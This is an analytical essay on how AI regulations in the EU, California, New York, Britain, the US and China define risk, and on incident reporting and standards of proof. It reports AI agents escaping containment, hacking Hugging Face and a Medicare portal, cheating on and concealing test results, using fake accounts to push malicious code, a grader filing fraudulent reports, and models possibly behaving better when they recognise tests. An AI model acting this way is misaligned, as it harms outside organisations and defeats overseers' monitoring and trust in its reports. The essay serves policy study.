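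These choices can remain in use after the arguments for them have weakened. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training). No company had trained a model with that many operations at the time, so the figure was a guess about where danger might begin. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but by the end of that year California and New York had put the same number in their laws. Meanwhile developers had learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer before answering, which a count of training operations does not measure.

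### "High-risk" and "systemic risk" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Fry describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, as an "unacceptable risk". "High-risk" systems include those used in education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Their makers must run a risk management process, put each system through a conformity assessment and register it in an EU database. Limited-risk systems carry lighter transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems carry none.

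A program that filters job applications or ranks candidates is on the high-risk list. The category depends on the use, so the program is high-risk without any evidence that it discriminates, and would remain so even if it proved perfectly fair. The provider has to examine the training data for bias and design the program so that a person can oversee it. During the negotiations, legislators added an exemption for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders, but systems that profile individuals don't qualify. A tool that claims to read applicants' emotions from a video interview falls under the ban on inferring emotions at work.

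Parliament and the member states negotiated this list rather than deriving it from a formula, and it now limits what can be added later. The European Commission may add a use only if it falls within an area already listed and poses a risk "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the systems already there. The Act contains no method for measuring equivalence.

Fry objects that the word "risk" suggests a calculable probability and severity, when for some AI technologies nobody can calculate either. That seems right, and the Act's list supports it. Fry also argues that risk categories tend to repeat dominant ideas about whose interests matter and to leave out marginalised groups. The list supports this argument less strongly, since job applicants, pupils and asylum seekers are among the people it protects. However, police and migration authorities did obtain exemptions from some public disclosure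 duties.

The risk that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon comes under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The high-risk list doesn't cover it, because nobody sells an AI system for that purpose. The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group, though the provider may argue otherwise.

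This wording is broad enough to cover both of the harms that researchers disagree about. The Act's preamble mentions models that lower the barriers to making weapons and models that give rise to harmful bias. The focus narrowed later, in the code of practice on how providers can comply. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must still consider whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights. Bias that ran through hundreds of hiring products would fall under that general duty rather than get its own required assessment, as weapons risks do.

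The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its duties for high-risk uses were due a year later, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for hiring software and the other listed uses. The duties covering the existing harm from hiring software will therefore take effect more than two years after the rules covering the feared harm from general-purpose models.

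### "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger developers must publish a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident.

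The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count. If a chatbot recites a microbiology textbook to someone who then poisons a hundred people, the incident falls outside the definition.

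New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" and lowers the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people. Hochul's aim of a common benchmark for the two states was sensible, but it meant that the threshold changed for administrative convenience, without any new evidence about disasters.

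| | Discriminatory hiring system | Help with a biological weapon | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" | Counts because of its use | Does not count | December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | May count if it comes from a general-purpose model, but is not a named risk | Counts as a named risk | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Does not count | Counts if expert-level and above the casualty or damage threshold | Since January 2026 |
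| New York, RAISE Act | Does not count | Counts on much the same terms as in California | January 2027 |

The American laws exclude the hiring system because of the kind of harm it does, not the amount. A screening program that wrongly rejects 200,000 people does so in 200,000 separate decisions, none of which kills anyone or destroys property. The phrase "a single incident" excludes harm that accumulates, much as Beck's council of experts overlooked heavily exposed groups by averaging.

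Legislators can reasonably reply that other laws already address hiring. California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated employment decisions since October 2025, and New York City requires employers to have such tools audited for bias every year. A rejected applicant in either place has more law to rely on than someone worried about engineered viruses had before 2026. But these rules mostly bind employers and the firms that act for them. The company that trained the underlying model can comply fully with its state's frontier law without checking whether the model rates applicants differently depending on their names.

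A legislature can address the social harms and safety risks of AI together. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill that has not become law, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced systems. Its text, as reproduced on congress.wiki, lists the erosion of civil liberties and of healthy labour markets alongside loss of control and use as a weapon.

### Two institutes with new names

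Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after Britain hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023. Neither institute can forbid a company to release a model. Their influence comes from what they choose to test, so changing their remit has much the same effect as changing the definition of AI risk.

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, including fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images, but he said the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the new name by saying that the staff had focused on security from the start.

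Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that he was deeply concerned to see bias explicitly cut from the remit. Both men had a point. The AI Security Institute's best-known tests had always been about weapons, hacking and the safeguards on models, so few of its staff had to change their work. But its founding programme had also included AI's effects on society, and the announcement ruled out bias, one of the best documented of these. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still pursue discrimination, but they don't have the institute's access to models before release.

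The word "security" has turned out to cover nearly as much as "safety". The institute tests frontier models for their ability to help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and for signs that they might escape control. It also studies how chatbots persuade people and how people come to depend on them emotionally, and since 2025 it has run a 15-million-pound funding programme for alignment research. The exclusions came from the sentence about bias, since the new name on its own excluded very little.

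The American change went further. The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. In March 2025 the magazine *Wired* reported that NIST had sent its outside research partners a new agreement, dropping "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asking them to put "reducing ideological bias" first. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

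The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on what the department called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That focus gives it less reason to work on dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as a future system that resists correction. Lutnick also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, two jobs that have little to do with safety in any usual sense.

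Critics of the new agreement feared that nobody in government would now check whether AI systems treated people differently by race, sex or income. Supporters saw it as correcting what they considered political censorship. Many safety researchers had expected the administration to close the institute, and were relieved that its testing for biological and cyber risks survived. Some testing for bias also continued. When the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured, among other things, how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. It now treated slanted answers as a harm to the country rather than to groups of people within it.

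Both remits have therefore continued to cover help with a biological weapon through every change of name and government, but neither includes the discriminatory hiring system.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes beyond testing and reporting. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. The bill is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-majority Congress. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it.

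The definition of a banned system changed within three weeks. On 3 September, the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on 23 September covered only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). A model that only equalled people across many tasks would have been illegal under the earlier wording but might be legal under the later one. The summary also did not specify whether systems would be compared with an average person or with the best specialist in each field, and today's models would perform very differently against the two.

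In both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Unlike the state laws, this test requires no casualty figure, but somebody must judge what a system could do in a situation that has never arisen.

In addition to the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the European presumption. Under the EU rules, reaching that threshold leads to assessments and paperwork, while under this bill it would stop the work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place.

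The most contentious part is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The list also includes the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

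Schlangen argues that this would outlaw AI already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they stated that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", and Schlangen notes that "greatly" does not apply to "automate".

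A defender could answer that current models automate only parts of AI research, not "the process" as a whole. That might mean they lack the first trait, but hardly that they lack the others. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident the sponsors cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. Those systems deceived people and broke into computers, so the charge is correct on this point.

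The sponsors might not mind, since banning precursors is meant to stop development before anyone builds superintelligence. But the wording doesn't separate the agents in the Hugging Face incident from ordinary office software. Almost any capable language model can deceive someone if a user asks it to, and a model that is good at virology can probably speed up both vaccine design and weapon design. California addresses the overlap between vaccine and weapon design by requiring expert-level help and a risk of mass casualties. The bill as reported requires only the capacity. Casar told reporters that not all AI would have to pause and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but the list does little to help him keep that promise.

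The 3 September summary provides for officials to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so a developer might be able to save a system this way. But nobody yet has a reliable way to remove the ability to deceive from a model that writes fluent prose.

Some critics share the sponsors' fears. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he sees a case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent and unilateral ban as going too far. Casar has since discussed a "skinny bill" confined to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would be easier to pass, but its drafters would have little existing text to build on, because the original bill uses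 the term once and never defines it, according to Reason.

The discriminatory hiring system is absent here as well. Roll Call reports that, in the week the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly he would use "superintelligence" for AI in general, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also said that whoever won superintelligence would win. The two American politicians trying to ban superintelligence meant something different by the word than the president, who had just promised to win it.

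### Official language in China and Britain

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in a party journal signals to officials what they may now say and worry about, but it doesn't create a duty for any developer.

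China's binding rules focus on different risks. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination. A technical document that followed in 2024 sorts 31 risks into five groups, with political content first and discrimination second. Neither help with weapons nor loss of control is among the headings. The British institute's change of name would also be hard to express in Chinese, because the usual word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security".

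Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was more cautious on 30 November 2026. He called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, whereas the *Qiushi* essay treats the first signs of escape as already visible. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These are mostly things for governments and companies to do, and their attraction is probably that countries with very different lists of harms could sign up to them. This approach also postpones the argument over which risks a company would have to disclose, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI bill will have to wait for the international principles.

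Other campaigners want Britain to identify superintelligent AI as a danger and ban its development. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one such group, ControlAI, is also working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans.

Burnham's proposal will also come up against an existing G20 position. Forkast, a news site, reports that at the start of September 2026 all the members endorsed the American-led Carolina Principles, which advise relying on each sector's existing rules instead of creating new regulators for AI. That works tolerably well for the hiring system, since most of these countries have employment law and somebody to enforce it, but no sector has a regulator for machines that improve themselves.

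## Who holds the evidence and who decides what caused a harm

A harm defined in a statute may still never lead to action, because somebody has to show that it occurred and that a particular system caused it. The records that would show this usually belong to the company that built or ran the system. Beck's second cluster of questions covers who sets the causal norms and who may demand which information from whom.

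### Many smokestacks

In *Risk Society*, Beck explained why a demand for strict causal proof usually cannot be met in cases of industrial pollution. The smoke over a town comes from many smokestacks, and the residents' illnesses could have other causes. German law relied on the polluter-pays principle, which works only if someone can identify the polluter.

Suppose a town has 700 cases of bronchitis in a normal year, and 1,000 after three equally dirty factories open. If nothing else has changed, the factories caused 300 of the cases. But the chance that factory smoke caused any one patient's illness is only 30 per cent, and the chance that a particular factory did is about 10 per cent. No patient can show that one factory probably caused their illness. A court that requires such proof will reject all 1,000 claims, even though the factories caused 300 of the illnesses.

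Beck thought that scientists' respectable habit of refusing to report unproven links protected polluters. A researcher who follows it does well professionally, but every unproven link is also a reason not to regulate emissions.

Japanese judges adopted a looser rule. According to Beck, they treated a statistical correlation between pollution levels and certain diseases as a causal connection, and ordered the polluting plants to pay damages. The best-known case is probably Yokkaichi, where in 1972 a court held six companies jointly responsible for residents' asthma. In the invented town, a court following this rule would recognise the 300 extra cases, but it would also blame the factories for some of the other 700, since nobody can tell the two groups apart. If a hard winter was the real cause of the extra cases, the court could wrongly blame the factories for those too. Beck said little about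 such errors. They seem acceptable where the alternative is to recognise no cases at all, but somebody still has to decide how strong a correlation must be.

People can also dispute the cause of a harm when there are only two possible sources. In their introduction to the English edition of Beck's book, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had deposited radioactive caesium on the farmers' hills. The contamination lasted much longer than scientists had predicted, and many farmers began to suspect the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. Scientists replied that they could clearly distinguish the two sources. The farmers had to take the scientists' word for this, even though the scientists had just been wrong about how long the contamination would last.

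Harm from AI often has several causes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal accident investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also listed Uber's poor safety management, weak oversight by the state and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged only the driver. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system that many people built. White and Lidskog cite her in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2021), alongside research in which AI professionals declined full responsibility for their systems and presented themselves as mediators between users, regulators and the technology.

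American law already has something like the Japanese rule for the discriminatory hiring system. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, applicants have been able to begin a case by showing that a practice rejects one group much more often than another, without proving why the employer rejected them in particular. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order did not change how hiring programs worked, but it gave federal officials less reason to count their effects as discrimination. Applicants can still sue privately, but they need the rejection rates, which are in the employer's files.

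### What an insider can reveal

Beck took up the problem of hidden evidence after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about its surveillance programmes. In *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), an interview for the London School of Economics blog EUROPP, he spoke of a "digital freedom risk". The catastrophe would be perfect global surveillance, which had not happened. Beck feared that people could live under it without noticing, because it involves no physical coercion. They would also have no physical sample to test, unlike the nursing mother in his earlier example, who could at least ask a laboratory to test her milk.

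Beck observed that the public knew of this risk only because of Snowden. He found some hope in that, since a system able to monitor everyone had proved vulnerable to one person with the courage to speak. That hope is rather thin, because no rule gave the public a right to see the documents, American prosecutors charged Snowden with espionage, and few people will accept exile to inform everyone else.

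A right to information would also cover only what somebody knows. White and Lidskog argue that even the people who develop AI systems do not fully understand them. When people complain that AI lacks transparency, they may mean commercial secrecy, the skill needed to read code, the complexity of the software or the opacity of a trained neural network. A law can end the secrecy, but a regulator with full access to a network may still be unable to explain what it did. White and Lidskog therefore want regulators to plan for ignorance instead of treating it as a gap that more research will close. That is sensible, but a company may also be ignorant because it has not examined records it already holds, which turned out to be a large part of the problem in 2026.

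### What developers must report

Legislators have begun to require reports of AI incidents. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The European AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

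These periods generally start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that does not look for incidents cannot miss the reporting deadline. For high-risk systems such as hiring software, the AI Act also sets a standard for deciding what caused a harm. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. This standard is fairly loose, closer to that of the Japanese courts than to the polluter-pays principle, but the provider is the first to apply it, and applies it to its own product.

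California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Reports go to officials and are exempt from the state's public records law, although the state will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

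SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They may report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, extends to contractors and job applicants. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. An engineer who took documents to a newspaper, as Snowden did, might be protected under the directive but would not be under SB 53.

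### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it ran without the safeguards usual for a public model. California's reporting duty probably did not apply, because the agent injured nobody and broke into somebody else's server rather than deceiving its developer.

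The dates below come from government correspondence that an Australian minister released in November, and from press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

| 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
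| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its server and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| By 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 23–24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI found the breach itself, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody in Australia had noticed it. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice that used the Hugging Face incident to illustrate the opportunities and risks of AI agents. The agency did not know that an agent from the same company had been inside a government server five weeks earlier.

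OpenAI then waited about four weeks to tell anyone. It said it needed time to investigate and wanted to give the government a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The company later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those weeks, Services Australia could not look for damage or repair a flaw it did not know about, so the wait was hard to justify even on OpenAI's own reasoning.

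Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government was not quick either. OpenAI had emailed a public tip-off inbox that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency took eleven days after reading the email to ask OpenAI for details. Such delays were not unusual for the agency. *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* (iTnews) describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator since 2018. The agency had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them.

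Each party's wording implied a different cause. OpenAI's email reported a "security vulnerability" and said its model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions", much as a security researcher might report a flaw to a system's owner. On that description, the problem was in the server. The government instead announced that the agent had hacked the portal, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, and Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable". In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

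A week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee for access "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Direction comes from the developer, whereas authorisation, which computer-crime laws depend on, usually comes from the computer's owner. Kwon's phrase may have been only a change of wording. The government had already said it would investigate whether the access was illegal.

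Outsiders could check some of this. Services Australia's testers confirmed the flaw, and OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence. But OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, which mattered most to Australians, came from its review of its own agent. The public knows the dates in such detail because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the minister had to produce almost 100 pages. Parliament can obtain ministers' emails this way, but not the records of an agent in California.

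OpenAI also judged which events were serious enough to disclose. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI decided the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". In Information Age's timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute just before it turned to Medicare. The two accounts may be compatible, since a failed attempt can look like an ordinary request. But someone who read only OpenAI's account would not have known about the possible conflict.

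### Nineteen published cases

The Medicare breach was one of a series. In September, OpenAI issued the first reports under its own disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company called the behaviour in them "unexpected or concerning", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

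In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", an internal model bypassed access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. OpenAI did not identify the website in its report, so outsiders could not compare the report with what the site's owner had seen. OpenAI had used a second AI model to grade the agent's work, but this grader did not consistently flag the behaviour. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. A company that relies on AI models to monitor other AI models may therefore have gaps in its evidence.

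OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since no law clearly required it to. It has also blocked live internet access in its research environments, and it believes its present monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff. But the whole record depends on a search that few others could afford. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's statement that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than 500,000 dollars a day. A regulator with a legal right to the same records would need a similar budget, or would have to ask the company to do the search.

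### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026 the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The team found that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, states that staff contained the incident within about an hour. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

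The public learned of the incident after a week, compared with about fourteen weeks for the Medicare breach. The institute had noticed the problem in its own network traffic soon after the tests, whereas OpenAI was searching old records. The institute could also have missed earlier incidents, and has since scanned around 40,000 earlier test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

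AISI ran the test 122 times on several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or about 8 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the figure for Mythos 5 alone, which is nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. The average over all the models therefore makes Mythos 5 look much safer than it was. Of the 19 separate actions AISI catalogued, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

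The institute was partly responsible, because it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see what the models could do. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that these choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both parties accepted some of the blame, although Beck's theory of organised irresponsibility suggests that each would blame the other. Candour was probably easier because neither faced an injured person asking for compensation.

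The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In the institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulated copies of the test. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated its targets as part of a simulation without valid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

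These findings affect who or what is to blame. If the model had simply mistaken real people for part of the exercise, the fault could lie with a confusing test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure (a model not reliably acting as intended), even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is a new norm for deciding what caused a harm, and it is demanding for developers, who can no longer excuse the behaviour by citing the model's stated belief. The norm seems justified here because the model's answers did not match its actions.

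The institute's wording became firmer over time. In August it reported that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In October AISI (2026) wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". The institute had moved from reporting that it had found no evidence of harm to asserting that no harm occurred, and a reader would need to know what it had examined in between to judge whether the change was justified.

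Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models may be better trained, or they may be more likely to recognise a test, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside it. Anthropic has the training records and the institute can rerun its tests, so each holds part of the evidence needed to settle the question. Both also have a stake in the answer, because Anthropic trained the model and the institute designed the test. Still, their interests differ, and both published conclusions drawn from the same transcripts, which gives outsiders more to compare than OpenAI's account of its own agents does.

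Preparing to share evidence with an outside evaluator can help a company find incidents it missed. On 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. It notified the organisations affected, but by late September it had not publicly named those in the first three cases, according to Smalley and Greig, so nobody else could ask them for their account.

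## What counts as proof of danger or safety

People who have the same test results can disagree about whether the results prove a danger, because some require stronger evidence than others. The answer to Beck's question about what counts as proof therefore depends on the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be before people accept that something is dangerous or safe. A strict standard for danger leads to fewer false alarms, in which people restrict something harmless, but more missed hazards, in which they allow something harmful.

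### Two ways of being wrong

The American philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that scientists cannot choose a standard of proof without judging how bad each mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner argued that an inspector should want much stronger evidence before passing a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before passing a batch of belt buckles that might be defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

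Statisticians make a similar choice when they set a significance level, the rate of false alarms they will tolerate when there is no real effect. The usual level is 5 per cent, so a test will wrongly flag about one in 20 harmless substances. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), examines how the choice of significance level affects toxicology. In any given experiment, researchers who use a laxer level detect more of the dangerous chemicals but also misjudge more of the harmless ones as dangerous. False alarms lead to unnecessary regulation, which costs industry money, and missed hazards lead to weak regulation, which damages public health. A larger experiment can reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about three million dollars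 in the 1990s.

### A rule for when to act

Algebra can show how the losses from the two kinds of error determine the standard of proof. Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict a product that is dangerous with probability p. A false alarm would cause a loss of F, and a missed hazard would cause a loss of M. For simplicity, assume that a restriction prevents all the harm and that a correct decision causes no loss.

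If the government restricts the product, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it allows the product, the expected cost is pM. Restricting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the government should restrict the product when

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the standard of proof, expressed as a probability. It depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

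Suppose two officials agree that an AI model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. One thinks a missed hazard would be just as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

| | M = F | M = 99F |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | 50% | 1% |
| Expected cost of restricting | 0.95F | 0.95F |
| Expected cost of allowing | 0.05F | 4.95F |
| Decision when p = 5% | Allow | Restrict |

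Neither official has made a factual mistake. More research confirming the 5 per cent would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about costs.

Courts apply much the same reasoning. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the probability of guilt needed to convict is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In most civil cases, courts treat a mistake against either side as equally bad, so a claimant only needs to be more likely right than wrong.

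As Beck stressed, false alarms and missed hazards often harm different people. A company that withholds a product bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from a missed hazard. If society's threshold for withholding a product is a 1 per cent chance of danger, but the company would bear only a ninety-ninth of the harm, the company's own threshold is 50 per cent, unless the law makes it pay for the rest. Its managers can therefore demand, in good faith, stronger evidence of danger than is right for everyone else.

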